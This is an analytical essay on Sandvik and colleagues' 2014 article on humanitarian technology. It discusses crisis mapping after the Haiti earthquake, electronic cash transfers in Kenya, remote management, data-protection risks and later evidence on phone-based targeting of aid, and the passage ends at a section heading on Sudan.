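# "Humanitarian technology: a critical research agenda" (2014) by Sandvik, Jumbert, Karlsrud and Kaufmann

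## Digital aid before 2014 and the case for optimism

*Humanitarian technology: a critical research agenda* (2014) is an article by Kristin Bergtora Sandvik, Maria Gabrielsen Jumbert, John Karlsrud and Mareile Kaufmann in the *International Review of the Red Cross*. It examines the use of mobile phones, social media, online maps, data analysis and electronic payments in wars and natural disasters. Most scholars who wrote about these tools at the time asked whether they could improve aid, for example by making it more effective or giving local people more control. Sandvik and colleagues asked how the tools change aid itself. They suspected that new tools also affect who has power over aid, who gets overlooked, and how far aid organisations answer to the people they help. The article relies mostly on secondary sources and sets out questions for research without trying to settle them.

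### Who delivers aid, and by what rules

When a disaster overwhelms a country's own services, outside help usually comes from United Nations agencies, the Red Cross and Red Crescent, and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Rich governments provide much of the money. Within the UN, the World Food Programme handles food, the refugee agency UNHCR helps people who have fled, and the Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) tries to coordinate everyone's work. The International Committee of the Red Cross works mainly in wars. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) links the national societies and concentrates on disasters.

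Many organisations work in humanitarian aid. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, those handling information alone included UN agencies, the World Bank, Google, Microsoft and groups of university volunteers, according to a list in the Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Haiti earthquake*. Nobody managed to count the NGOs there; a UN policy report, OCHA's *Humanitarianism in the Network Age* (2013), gives estimates from 3,000 to 20,000. Even so, neighbours do most of the rescuing. Meier (2011), in *New information technologies and their impact on the humanitarian sector*, cites an estimate that outside relief accounts for no more than 10% of survival in emergencies.

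Aid organisations justify their presence by four principles. Humanity means relieving suffering wherever it occurs. Impartiality means helping according to need alone, and neutrality means taking no side in a conflict. Independence means keeping aid free of anyone's political, military or commercial aims. They also have a duty to "do no harm", which began as a medical rule and now covers all the effects of intervening in a crisis. For example, a food distribution that feeds every family in a village can still do harm if it attracts armed men.

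The basic digital tool was the mobile phone. Agencies used text messages to warn people of danger, to survey them about food shortages, and to ask whether aid had arrived. Other tools built on the phone and the internet:

- Crowdsourcing means gathering small pieces of information or work from a large number of people, usually online.
- Crisis mapping places such reports on a map, often within hours.
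- Big-data analysis looks for patterns in records that people leave behind without intending to, such as phone companies' logs, which can show where a population has fled.
- E-transfers deliver aid as money or credit by card or phone. In 2008 the charity Concern Worldwide used the Kenyan phone-payment service M-PESA to send cash to people in remote areas after election violence.

Sandvik and colleagues limited their scope to the information and communication tools that the IFRC had examined a year earlier. They left out biometric identification and drones, although these were also spreading.

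### Haiti and the crisis map

Accounts of humanitarian technology commonly treat the Haiti earthquake as the "game changer", as Sandvik and colleagues note. It struck on 12 January 2010 with a magnitude of 7.0 and killed more than 230,000 people, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* (2010). The established system for disaster information focused on helping teams of responders share information with each other. Within hours of the earthquake, students at Tufts University, near Boston, had started a different approach.

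They used Ushahidi (Swahili for "testimony"), free mapping software that Kenyans had first used in 2008 to report violence after an election. At first the students collected reports from Facebook, Twitter and other online sources. Within days the phone company Digicel provided a short number, 4636, that anyone in Haiti could text with a need and a location. One message came from a block near the market in Croix-des-Bouquets, where people were very hungry and had received nothing. About 1,200 volunteers from the Haitian diaspora, spread over 49 countries, translated some 80,000 texts and worked out where the senders were. By Meier's count, only the most urgent texts, about 1,500 or 2%, went onto the map. With reports from other sources added, the map came to show nearly 4,000 events.

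Finding the right spot was hard at first because half of Port-au-Prince was missing from Google's map. Volunteers from OpenStreetMap, a free map that anyone can edit, traced the streets from satellite pictures and made more than 1.4 million edits in a month.

Some responders relied on the map. The head of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency called it the most comprehensive and up-to-date available. A US Marine Corps email described a team that went to check a report near Grand Goâve, found two old women and a girl with serious injuries, and evacuated them. The writer believed there were hundreds of such stories, but this was an impression formed during the operation, and Meier, who passed it on, was Ushahidi's director of crisis mapping.

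The project also sought an outside evaluation. In *Independent Evaluation of the Ushahidi Haiti Project*, Morrow, Mock and colleagues (2011) assessed its effectiveness, efficiency and relevance during the first two weeks, 12 to 26 January. Among other things, they asked how widely organisations used the map, how well the volunteers explained it to people on the ground, and whether it met a real need.

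In a passage quoted by Nieman Lab, the Knight Foundation's *Lessons from Haiti* says that "limited numbers" of responders tried to use crowdsourced reports to decide where to send search teams and supplies. It describes their efforts as "not systemic" but "nonetheless groundbreaking". The foundation had funded Ushahidi, so its reservation probably deserves more weight than its praise. Meier, too, reports that the large aid organisations doubted the map's reliability and did not know what to do with it. They were already struggling with the volume of information. Two weeks after the earthquake, an OCHA mission was receiving an email a minute that someone had to read, classify and forward, and some experts judged 90% of the reports sent to Ushahidi to be repetition or noise.

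Benetech's *Crowdsourced data is not a substitute for real statistics* (2011) makes a more technical objection, that clusters of text messages could not show rescuers where buildings had collapsed. A map of buildings from before the earthquake was already a better guide to the damage, because areas with more buildings had more damaged ones. In the Haitian data, areas with more messages had slightly fewer damaged buildings, perhaps because people moved away from the ruins before texting.

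On the blog iRevolutions, Meier defended the messages on other grounds, comparing the dismissal of Haitians' texts to keeping Haitians out of LogBase, the UN compound where agencies met. Meier told of a Haitian NGO representative who was refused entry and felt like a foreigner in their own country. This does not answer Benetech's criticism, but it does not need to, because a message that a particular block has no food can be worth acting on even if the stream of messages is useless for finding rubble. Benetech itself acknowledged that crowdsourcing has many valuable uses in a crisis.

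### The optimists' case

The best argument for the new tools starts from how badly the old system worked. OCHA reviewed five years of evaluations and found that few agencies had asked local people what they needed or told them what to expect. Before the 2010 floods in Pakistan, a European weather centre had forecast a high risk of flooding, but the forecasts never reached the country because the centre had no agreement with Pakistan's government and did not publish them. In Dadaab, a complex of refugee camps in Kenya, more than 70% of new arrivals in 2011 did not know how to register for aid. Ordinary aid data also fell short of the standard that critics applied when they called crowdsourced reports unrepresentative. OCHA judged the new sources no less representative or reliable than the old ones in a crisis.

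Phones also let affected people report what was happening to them and receive information about aid. During floods in Manila in August 2012, Kassy Pajarillo tweeted the address where her mother and grandmother were trapped. Officials following the messages sent a military truck, and the family survived. In Isiolo, Kenya, text messages announcing food deliveries cut the time needed to unload the trucks from three or four hours to 30 minutes, because people knew when to come.

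Volunteers far away could then process information on a scale that agencies could not. In 2010 two UNHCR employees spent four weeks studying satellite images of the Afgooye corridor, near Mogadishu, Somalia, to estimate how many displaced people lived there. A year later 168 volunteers examined nearly 4,000 images of a larger area in 120 hours. They marked over a quarter of a million features. The software counted a feature as a shelter only if three people had marked it independently, which left about 47,500 shelters. Meier thought such cases showed what volunteers could add if agencies learned to work with them.

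A second claim was that information is itself a form of aid. The IFRC had said so in 2005, and its *World Disasters Report 2013* repeated it, listing access to information and communication as a basic need alongside food, water, shelter and health. In practice this would mean repairing phone networks early, funding local radio, and putting wind-up radios in relief packages. Information that people can use themselves lets them set their own priorities, whereas an agency that collects data to decide what they need is still deciding for them. OCHA ranks information equally with water, food and shelter in its summary, but in a later chapter it concedes that information alone will not save lives and ranks it shortly after them. The later position is easier to defend and is enough to support the practical proposals.

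The boldest claim came from OCHA, which expected a fundamental shift in power "from capitals and headquarters to the people aid agencies ...". The reasoning was that agencies had power partly because they controlled what anyone knew about a disaster. Once anybody could produce, share and act on information, people could name their own needs and find help without asking permission. Meier's favourite example was the "help map" that bloggers built during the Russian forest fires of 2010, without needing approval from any aid agency. The map listed both needs and offers of help, and gathered more than 600 reports in its first week. Volunteers also opened a call centre to match needs with offers and to include people without internet access.

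### What the optimists admitted

These authors all recognised that technology could do harm and that they had not proved its benefits. OCHA acknowledged that there was "little quantitative assessment" of the new methods and "almost no baseline data". Of 12,757 maps made with Ushahidi, 93% held fewer than ten reports. In 2012, volunteers preparing data on South Sudan produced 15,271 records in three days. Hours before they finished, they received an official atlas that already contained much of the same information. Meier could not find out what decisions a UN crisis map of Libya had influenced in 2011. When asked about the impact of such maps, one OCHA official replied, "What was the impact of the last map you looked at?" This is a fair reply to anyone who singles out digital maps, but it does not show that either digital or conventional maps had an impact.

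Unequal access was another difficulty. The IFRC warned that the poor, the uneducated and women are the least likely to have the technology and the most vulnerable to disasters. A 2011 Gallup poll found that 76% of South Africans with more than nine years of education owned a mobile phone, compared with 10% of people in the Central African Republic with less than four. A map built from text messages could therefore have precise information about the senders but none about anyone else. Moving decisions closer to communities also did not guarantee that everyone in them would be heard. In Haiti's camps, committees of middle-aged men had often appointed themselves to deal with aid agencies.

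The information could be dangerous in wars, so the volunteers who mapped Libya kept the full map behind a password. They released a public version after a 24-hour delay, without sources or descriptions, and did not contact anyone inside the country. During the Egyptian uprising of 2011, the government set up its own Ushahidi map to mislead activists. Meier found that the data-protection standards of humanitarian organisations did not mention social media.

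Even accurate and timely information might change nothing. In *Humanitarianism in the Network Age*, an admiring review that shares its title with the UN report, Meier recalled that early-warning systems had warned about Somalia for eleven months before the famine of 2011, yet aid still came too late. This is a problem for the claim about power, since people who can describe their needs may still depend on others to fund the aid. OCHA accepted that power remained with a limited number of decision-makers and said that changing this was a matter of political will.

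The optimists and their critics listed much the same risks but drew different conclusions from them. Sandvik had written the chapter on "the risks of technological innovation" in the *World Disasters Report 2013*, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), and Meier was another of the report's main contributors. OCHA concluded that the opportunities "clearly outweigh" the challenges, and proposed common standards, ethical guidelines and more training. Sandvik and colleagues saw this as the usual response, in which agencies treated possible harm as a reason for better organisation, better equipment or clearer rules. They argued that such improvements have effects of their own, because technology alters how people relate to each other and what they understand protection to mean.

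### From pilot project to article

The article grew out of a small project at PRIO, which Jumbert led from May to December 2013 under the Norwegian Centre for Humanitarian Studies. The project's immediate purpose was to help Norway develop a policy on humanitarian technology. The Norwegian government had acknowledged that new tools brought ethical, legal and practical problems, but had so far done little about them. The project's description, *Critical Humanitarian Technology*, opens with almost the same sentence as the article, about the "considerable optimism" of the humanitarian enterprise. The researchers shared some of that optimism and expected robots and nanotechnology to change relief "in new and exciting ways". They were especially interested in drones, whose makers had begun to market themselves as humanitarian.

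The article dropped the subject of drones and widened the argument to five lines of inquiry: humanitarian space, new partnerships, the distribution of resources, relations between helpers and helped, and new vulnerabilities. The journal published it online on 3 December 2014, and it appears on pages 219–242 of volume 96, issue 893.

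## What the article argues about power and accountability

*Humanitarian technology* starts from the claim that technology is not bad, but not neutral either. The tools an aid agency uses have other people's choices built into them, such as the categories on a registration form. The agency adapts the tool to its work and then, often without noticing, adapts its work to the tool. The article calls this relationship "mutually constitutive", meaning that technology and aid help shape each other. It argues that the relationship predates the mobile phone, because humanitarian work has always used technology, even if that was pen and paper.

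Sandvik and colleagues recommend borrowing from science and technology studies, a field that examines how social interests shape machines and how machines then change relations between people. The main lesson they take from it is to ignore claims of novelty and look for where power is, what it looks like and how it operates. They also think it is misleading to sort technologies into liberating and oppressive ones, because the same tools open up some ways of communicating and close off others. Commentators had first celebrated social media as a force for freedom in the Arab Spring, then condemned the internet as a propaganda tool in Syria.

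Sandvik and her colleagues reject two other approaches in a single sentence. One is Luddism, or opposition to technology as such, which they consider pointless because the technology "is not going away". The other is the "gap study", which compares what a policy or technical standard requires with what staff do. They suggest that innovation may move too fast for such comparisons, and that people adapt tools to local conditions. They call this "generally acknowledged" but cite nobody. A better objection, which follows from their own thesis, is that a gap study takes the standard for granted. A researcher might discover that an agency failed to encrypt a list of refugees, but would have no reason to ask whether the agency needed the list. Gap studies are still useful, and some of the article's best evidence about data is of this kind.

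Sandvik and colleagues use the word "accountability" often but never define it. In ordinary use, an agency is accountable to people if it has to explain its actions to them and they can do something about it when it acts badly. Sandvik (2014) complained in *Humanitarian Innovation, Humanitarian Renewal?* that discussions of innovation largely neglected accountability, although it had been central to debates about aid for two decades. The article's five lines of inquiry partly address this neglect. In each, technology brings new people or organisations into aid, or moves existing ones further away, which makes it less clear who must answer to the recipients.

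### Humanitarian space as a political arena

Aid workers usually use "humanitarian space" to mean their freedom to work by their principles. After years of attacks and obstruction in places such as Afghanistan, Darfur and Syria, many believed this space was shrinking and valued technology as a way to preserve it. Staff who cannot enter a district can survey its residents by text message and manage local colleagues over Skype.

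Sandvik and colleagues reply that this story depends on a golden age of non-political aid that never existed. They prefer Dorothea Hilhorst and Bram Jansen's description of humanitarian space as an arena where donors, agencies, soldiers, companies and affected people negotiate over aid. Collinson and Duffield explain in *Paradoxes of presence* (2013) that this negotiation can include anything from written statements to violence and gossip.

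On this view, people use new tools in struggles that are already under way. Afghans told Collinson and Duffield's research team that village elders commonly drew up the lists of who deserved help, and many accused elders, officials and commanders of taking a share. Even if an agency put such a list on a tablet and paid everyone on it by phone, the elders might still decide who was on it. Armed groups can use the same media as aid workers. Radio has historically been the most important information technology in humanitarian work, and in 1994 a Rwandan radio station helped to incite genocide. Sandvik and colleagues conclude that technology may protect aid workers from physical danger but will not save them from politics.

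An agency that learns about needs from data may assume that people who leave no digital traces need nothing, and it will not receive their complaints either. In 2014 only 12% of Ugandans and 8% of Pakistanis were online. OCHA's prediction that information would move power towards affected people therefore applies, at best, to those with a connection.

### Partners with other obligations

Agencies need companies because companies own most of the phone networks and payment systems, and much of the data. Donors encouraged partnerships between the two, hoping for greater efficiency. In 2012, for instance, the World Food Programme and MasterCard announced a global partnership to deliver "digital food". Sandvik and colleagues call such arrangements "new settlements", meaning new understandings of who does what in aid and by what right.

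Some critics regarded all partnerships with business as an erosion of humanitarian values. "Humanitarian technology" is more careful, because the partnerships vary so much, but it points out that companies can gain good publicity and a way into new markets by calling their work "humanitarian". Military and surveillance companies had particular reason to want the label because they were looking for both customers and legitimacy.

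The article's clearest example of the accountability problem comes from Leah Campbell's account of cash aid for Syrian refugees in Lebanon. The aid agency contracts a bank to deliver the money. The refugees are neither the bank's customers nor parties to the contract, and the bank is not accountable to humanitarian principles. If a card stops working, a refugee can complain to the agency, which can complain to the bank, but the contract gives the refugee no direct claim against the bank. The bank must also satisfy its own owners and regulators. Even Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook are subject to governments' regulations and security policies, which limits how far they can protect an agency's data.

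Recipients also have little bargaining power, since people in an emergency may accept terms they would otherwise refuse. In 2014 these partnerships had few guidelines or codes of conduct, and Sandvik and colleagues expected confidentiality agreements to make the partnerships hard to study.

### Aid that depends on a network

The third line of inquiry is who receives aid and who distributes it. WFP expected to deliver almost a third of its assistance as cash, vouchers or "digital food" by 2015. An e-transfer typically needs a phone or bank network, a payment company and a local agent who turns the credit into money or goods, and any of these can fail. Northern Uganda lacked mobile coverage, remote parts of the Philippines had few banks, and agents outside Port-au-Prince were unprepared. In WFP's Kenyan pilot, late payments led some recipients to take on short-term debt. Sandvik and colleagues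 conclude that technology creates dependencies that can make a crisis worse when something fails.

If an agency's own food convoy breaks down, the agency knows who is at fault, but responsibility for a missing e-transfer may lie with any of several organisations, most of them outside the agency's control.

Sandvik and colleagues are also suspicious of the thinking behind e-transfers. Development organisations had invested heavily in "financial inclusion", the idea that bank accounts, savings and credit would make poor people less dependent on aid. The paper observes that this idea suits a humanitarian agenda that helps people in need without redistributing wealth. It accepts that recipients in Kenya preferred e-transfers to food distributions, partly because they gave them more choice. But choosing groceries is different from having a say in who qualifies for aid or how much they get, and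 calling both "empowerment" makes them easy to confuse.

### Remote management and Duffield's critique

On remote management, Sandvik et al. rely heavily on Mark Duffield, a University of Bristol scholar and Oxfam's former representative in Sudan. In *Disaster-Resilience in the Network Age*, Duffield (2013) urged agencies to understand exactly what "cyber-humanitarianism" involved before embracing it.

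The critique begins with two conflicting pressures on aid agencies. Attacks on the UN in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere made agencies avoid risk, while donors valued those that could "stay and deliver" in dangerous places. In response, many agencies kept their programmes open but moved their international staff into fortified compounds. Collinson and Duffield, whose account is based on fieldwork in South Sudan and Afghanistan between late 2010 and early 2012, call this trend "bunkerisation". Managers ran programmes from a safe distance through local employees, subcontractors and new technologies.

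This arrangement shifts danger onto national and local staff, who make up more than 90% of aid workers in the field. They suffer much higher rates of attack and death than international staff, yet they usually get less security training and protection. Responsibility also becomes less clear as work passes from one organisation to another, and managers who cannot visit a project have what Collinson and Duffield call "an alibi for not knowing" how it turned out. Afghans in their study said they had almost no contact with foreign aid workers. A farmer in Helmand complained that the foreigners stayed in the district centre and met only a few elders, who were the ones to benefit.

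Duffield objects that the technology replaces knowledge gained on the ground with simulated closeness. He later developed the point in *Convirtiéndose en virtual…. Viviendo entre ruinas. Hacia una crítica del humanitarismo digital* (2015), using the example of Syria, where international agencies were largely absent but tracked refugees across borders through linked databases. Sandvik and colleagues add that agencies then expect affected people to do more for themselves, as first responders and as sources of feedback. Both sides may overestimate how much influence this gives them. Jumbert, Karlsrud and Sandvik warned in *New Technology* (2014), a newspaper commentary they expanded for a blog, that remote management could reinforce itself, since being able to work from behind walls helps to justify staying there.

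The evidence for the withdrawal is stronger than the evidence that technology made it worse. Collinson and Duffield blame the withdrawal on insecurity, donors' demands, insurance, the influence of security advisers and the culture of aid organisations. Most of the harm they describe comes from contracts and unequal treatment of staff, and would exist without the technology. The technology's effect also depends on what it replaces. A text-message survey is worse than a conversation but may be much better than no information. Sandvik and colleagues say that technology is "exacerbating" remote management, but they don't give the evidence this claim would need, which is cases where staff could have visited but stayed away because they had the tool.

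"Humanitarian technology" makes a stronger case about the people technology brings into aid. Daniel Gilman of OCHA gave the example of a phone application for registering recipients. It involves a developer, a phone or satellite company, an internet provider, a data-storage company and government regulators, and the person registering sees none of them.

Online volunteers raise a similar difficulty. Many have no training in privacy or security, and it is unclear whether they consider themselves bound by humanitarian standards. The Standby Task Force, a network of volunteer mappers, does not communicate with affected communities because its members are not equipped for that responsibility. This is sensible, but people then have no obvious way to tell the volunteers that something on a map is wrong or dangerous. Newcomers can also get in the way of those with experience. After the Haiti earthquake,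 the *New York Times*, CNN, Google and others ran separate lists of missing people, which duplicated each other and the Red Cross's long-established tracing service.

### Data and the people in it

*Humanitarian technology* argues that data collection involves trade-offs at three levels. For individuals, the trade-off is between speed and privacy, because assessing risks, obtaining consent and securing records all take time. Staff may not know which records are sensitive, since the name of someone who reported an offence can seem harmless one week and be a matter of life and death the next. Organisations have to choose between spending money on security and on aid. Across the whole system, combining data helps agencies coordinate, but it also lets an intruder find more in one place.

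Combining data also produces the "mosaic effect", in which records that each seem anonymous can identify people when put together. Suppose one agency publishes food rations by village and household size, and another publishes clinic visits by village, household size and type of injury. Neither list includes names, but if a village has only one household of eleven people, anyone with both lists and some local knowledge could find out which family has a member with a bullet wound. Sandvik and colleagues report that the effect had been demonstrated with commercial data but that its dangers in aid were little understood, so they were describing a plausible risk that nobody had yet measured.

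Sandvik and her colleagues acknowledge that what is called a "trade-off" is often just poor planning. Agencies shared data with partners, donors and local authorities without much thought, and often had no clear plan for disposing of it when they left. They also tended to collect more than they needed, in case it proved useful. The Red Cross's protection standards had pointed out in 2013 that agencies could gather less. Doing so removes some of the dilemma, since data that was never collected doesn't need protection and can't be stolen.

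Accountability is probably weakest in the handling of personal data. Agencies often assumed that people who sent in information had consented to its use. Hostile groups had already gained control of entire organisations' data, usually without the organisations' knowledge, so nobody could warn the people in the files. Someone who does not receive a food ration knows that something has gone wrong, but a person whom a militia finds through a leaked list may never learn where the information came from. Sandvik and colleagues noted that people often dismissed privacy as a Western "luxury problem", a view that is hard to defend when losing privacy can lead to death.

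### The test against humanitarian principles

The conclusion asks what is humanitarian about humanitarian technology, and takes three of the principles in turn.

Technology serves the principle of humanity if it allows agencies to help more people. But the principle also depends on respect for people and an understanding of their situation, and Sandvik and colleagues fear that both will diminish if aid workers rarely meet the people they help.

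On neutrality, *Humanitarian technology* rejects the idea that machines could take sides less than humans do. People with their own backgrounds and preferences use the systems, and the results depend on the categories that someone has entered. This argument confuses two meanings of neutrality. A database can reflect its designers' assumptions, and so fail to be neutral in the general sense, without favouring either side in a war. *Lost in digital translation?* (Devidal, 2024), by a policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, separates the two meanings in a footnote. The 2014 article also argues that unfamiliar devices and new ways of gathering information can feed hostility in a conflict where people are already suspicious, which bears more directly on the humanitarian principle of neutrality.

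The article is most convincing on impartiality. A digital register can help ensure that everyone on it receives the aid they are due, whatever their race, gender or politics, but it doesn't help people who are not on it. If aid arrives by phone, people may also need network coverage, a handset and some financial knowledge to receive it, so who gets help no longer depends only on need.

Sandvik and colleagues mention independence, the fourth humanitarian principle, only once, in a list of principles that volunteers may not know, and they do not explain why they otherwise leave it out. The omission is strange because their section on partnerships deals almost entirely with questions of independence. An agency that distributes aid through a company's payment system has an interest in keeping that company happy. If it stores its data with a company that must obey a government's security laws,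 it may not be able to keep the data from that government. Sandvik and colleagues supply nearly all the premises for arguing that new technologies threaten independence, but they never make the argument. *Is Use of Cyber-Based Technology in Humanitarian Operations …?* (2018), a working paper from the Singapore institute RSIS, later made it, and Devidal examines all four principles.

### How far the argument reaches

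The article's reliance on secondary sources limits how much it can establish. It takes the practical problems of e-transfers from other people's reports, and the claim that "algorithms have politics" from a seminar remark and comparable work on security. Three of its five lines of inquiry build on an unpublished manuscript by Sandvik, which appeared in revised form as Sandvik (2016), in *The humanitarian cyberspace*. This is acceptable in a research agenda, which sets out what deserves study, but readers should treat the mechanisms as hypotheses. The article also discusses wars and natural disasters together, while acknowledging that the two may present different problems. For example, a list of names that is fairly safe after a flood could be deadly in a civil war.

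Leaving out biometrics and drones kept the subject manageable, but biometrics would have been a good test of the argument. According to Duffield, UNHCR experimented with biometric registration of refugees from 2001 and made it official policy in 2010. Biometrics make the questions about consent and leaked data even more serious, because a refugee can't replace a fingerprint the way they can replace a lost bank card.

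The article also largely omits one side of its thesis that aid and technology shape each other. A footnote explains that there is no space to discuss how aid shapes technology, for example by lending it a good reputation. The discussion of companies seeking legitimacy touches on this, but otherwise the article covers only technology's influence on aid. This brings it closer to the technological determinism it criticises in others.

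They also seem to contradict themselves about remedies. They fault agencies for answering every worry with clearer standards and similar measures, but their own proposals amount to clearer standards too. They end by warning that new tools may do harm without "further reflection on their impact and a regulating framework". In the same year, three of them advised Norway to support data systems designed for crises, with proper security and consent. Sandvik (2014), in *A Humanitarian Technology Policy Agenda for 2016*, listed "enabling and regulating" volunteer groups as a research topic.

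The two positions are compatible if the complaint is that agencies treat such improvements as sufficient. Better encryption makes a leak less likely, but it leaves the agency free to collect whatever it likes and gives the people in the database no new rights. A framework could go further by requiring agencies to show that they need the data at all, or by giving recipients a direct claim against a bank that loses their money. Such rules would change who answers to whom, which is the article's stated concern. But the article does not make this distinction or say who would write or enforce the framework. An agency could therefore adopt a new code of conduct and believe, with some justification, that it had followed the article's advice.

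## What later evidence shows about payments, exclusion and data

*Humanitarian technology* gives more figures on electronic payment than on any other subject, and the main ones come from Kenya. Sandvik and colleagues describe a pilot in which the World Food Programme (WFP), MasterCard and Equity Bank put "digital food" on debit cards. They report that this cost 15% less than handing out food, that recipients preferred it, and that 74% of recipients did not at first receive their money. The first two findings are sound within limits, but the article conflates two different schemes. The 74% figure is hard to trace.

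### Two schemes in Kenya

The larger scheme was Cash for Assets, which WFP ran with the Kenyan government in dry counties in the east and near the coast. People short of food worked on community projects to prepare for drought and were due about 3,000 shillings ($35) a month from WFP. CGAP, a research group hosted by the World Bank, commissioned a case study of the scheme. *Piloting E-Payments for Food Assistance in Kenya* (Zimmerman and Bohling, 2014), a summary of that study, reports that the 15% saving comes from the scheme's pilot, which had 5,000 recipients in 2011. Recipients preferred the payments to food and ate as much as before. By January 2012 WFP had expanded the scheme to 80,000 people.

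Better Than Cash Alliance's *First There Was Cash-for-Assets* explains that MasterCard's "digital food" was a small offshoot for 327 families in the town of Merti. These families could use their cards only to buy food at five approved shops. They liked the choice of groceries, and they also liked the restriction to food because it helped them budget. Since they could not withdraw cash, the article's account of recipients rushing to withdraw their money must describe Cash for Assets.

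The article's list of "the project's" problems has a similar flaw, because it combines problems from four separate programmes described in its source, CGAP's *E-Payments in Low-Income Settings*. Only the difficulty of channelling cash concerns WFP in Kenya. The other problems belonged to the programmes in Haiti, Uganda and the Philippines. The list still supports the article's general point about infrastructure, but it makes one project look worse than it was.

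Zimmerman and Bohling's summary does not include the 74% figure for late payment, but it does call late payment the most criticised part of the scheme. The nearest footnote in the article leads to Leah Campbell's report on cash aid in Lebanon. Sandvik and colleagues may have found the number in CGAP's full case study, which they cite for neighbouring details, but for now it is best treated as unconfirmed. Even if it is right, it means little unless we know which payment was late and by how long.

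CGAP's *Electronic G2P Payments* (2014), which compares the four programmes, describes the Kenyan payments as monthly "but rarely on time". People often received two or three months' money at once. The delays were partly technical. WFP had begun with Excel spreadsheets, and its partners, who were used to distributing food with paper records, now had to collect enough accurate detail to open bank accounts. Mistakes held up registration for so long that Equity Bank's unused accounts went dormant, and the bank had to reopen thousands of them. But WFP also depended on uncertain donor funding, which could have delayed food aid just as easily.

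Because nobody knew when the next payment would come, recipients all went to the bank's local agents on the same day. The agents ran out of cash, and some recipients said agents made them buy goods instead. One woman received less than half her usual amount and assumed the agent had stolen the rest. Equity had given recipients 13 weeks of financial training, but they had no chance to practise entering their PINs.

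The article omits the detail that bears most on its argument about accountability. WFP had meant to cover the fee for one withdrawal per payment. Equity, the bank, then changed what it paid its agents without consulting the scheme's managers, and WFP's contribution no longer covered many recipients' fees. The change in effect reduced their aid, and WFP learned of it afterwards. When Zimmerman and Bohling asked the leader of WFP's innovations team what she would change if she could start again, she said she would create a hotline for recipients.

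Reliable payment does not necessarily give people more control. CGAP found that Uganda's programme usually paid on time and that recipients had few complaints about agents. The programme managed this partly by letting agents enter recipients' PINs, and one group of recipients hardly knew they had PINs.

### Paying by phone or by hand

The 15% saving came from a Kenyan pilot that changed two things at once, replacing food with money and hand delivery with electronic delivery. WFP never tried handing out banknotes, because it thought this too risky given the level of corruption, according to ALNAP's *Cash for assets*. The saving therefore shows that electronic money was cheaper than food, but not whether it was cheaper than banknotes. Zimmerman and Bohling also do not say whether the calculation included Equity's large investment in agents and equipment, or the trips that recipients made to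 collect money that had not arrived.

In *Payment Mechanisms and Antipoverty Programs*, Aker, Boumnijel and colleagues (2016) report a randomised trial in Niger of emergency transfers that Concern Worldwide made to women in 96 villages after a drought. In a third of the villages, women received a mobile phone and their money through it. In another third, they received cash by hand. In the remaining villages, they received cash by hand and a phone, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the payment method from the effect of owning a phone.

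All three groups were due the same amount, but households paid by phone had diets 9–16% more varied than the others, and their children ate about a third of a meal more per day. Aker and colleagues attribute this partly to women spending less time travelling and queuing, and partly to women having more say in how the household spent the money. Phone payments are more private than cash, which people queue for in public.

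This trial is the optimists' best evidence on payments, stronger than anything from Kenya. It shows that the method of payment can matter in itself, even where few people have used mobile money before. But an aid agency supplied the phones and was closely involved, and the trial does not show what happens when a bank changes its fees or an agent runs out of cash.

Some of the obstacles in Kenya have since shrunk. WFP wanted to use mobile money in 2010 but gave up because the network was too weak. In November 2024 the government moved its cash transfers from banks to mobile money, according to Development Pathways' *From Cash to Code* (2025), which describes Kenya as a largely cashless economy. The country's Hunger Safety Net Programme now pays 133,800 regular recipients in eight northern counties and can reach up to 679,120 more after a drought or other climate shock, according to Oxford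 Policy Management's *HSNP3 operational monitoring synthesis report* (2025). The ability to expand this quickly is probably the strongest practical argument for registering and paying people electronically, though it does not ensure that they are paid on time.

Newer evidence also complicates the idea that fewer restrictions mean more empowerment. *Cash Transfer Models and Debt in the Kalobeyei Settlement* compares two kinds of aid for refugees in north-western Kenya, one restricted to food from approved shops and one they could spend as they liked. Unrestricted cash had broadly positive results and let people buy necessities other than food. Yet fewer than a third of respondents preferred it, and two-thirds had no preference. Together with the families in Merti who liked their locked cards, this suggests that recipients may care less about the restriction than aid experts do. It doesn't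 show that they would have chosen either scheme if they had been asked to design one.

The critics' claim concerns what happens when a payment goes wrong, so measuring diets or average costs cannot settle it. Researchers would need to follow individual payments in programmes that use different methods and record how many fail, how long each failure lasts, whom the recipient complains to and who makes up the loss.

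### Who is missing from the data

Sandvik and colleagues asked whether people who do not leave enough "digital breadcrumbs" would fall outside humanitarian aid. Many people still leave very few. In five of the countries covered by Better Than Cash Alliance's *Improving Humanitarian Payments Through Digital Innovation*, more than half the population had no mobile handset, and phone ownership was seven percentage points higher among men than among women. The law also prevented refugees in Jordan and Turkey from having bank accounts at the time of that study.

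Togo provided the first large test of the article's question. In 2020 the government needed to send emergency money to poor people during the pandemic, but it had no register of household incomes and could not safely send out survey teams. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers first used satellite images and other data to find the poorest districts. They then surveyed a sample of phone users about their living standards and trained a model to estimate poverty from patterns of calls, texts and data use. They applied the model to every other subscriber in those districts, and the programme sent mobile money to those estimated to be poorest.

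Aiken and colleagues measured how often each method would have missed people poor enough to qualify. The phone method made 4–21% fewer of these errors than the location-based alternatives the government had considered, but 9–35% more than methods that would have needed a full register of households, which Togo did not have. The result supports using phone data in an emergency when nothing better is available, but not as a permanent replacement for asking people about their lives.

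These comparisons mostly concern people who already had phones. A model trained on phone records can rank a poor subscriber too low, which counts as an error in the study, but it can't rank someone without a phone at all. The programme also paid by phone, so people without one would have had trouble receiving the money even if they had been selected.

More recent research supports a narrower use of phone data. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of choosing poor households in Bangladesh: a short household survey, nominations by neighbours, and predictions from phone records. The survey was the most accurate, but adding another household costs almost nothing with phone records, which matters most when a programme is very large and each payment is small. This evidence suggests that programmes partly have to choose between spending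 money on finding the right people and giving it to more of them, which is as much a political choice as a technical one.

To answer the article's question directly, researchers would have to visit a random sample of homes, including those without phones, after a digital programme and count the poor people who received nothing. They would also need to separate people the model overlooked from those who lacked a handset, identity papers or a signal, because these problems have different remedies.

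### Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms

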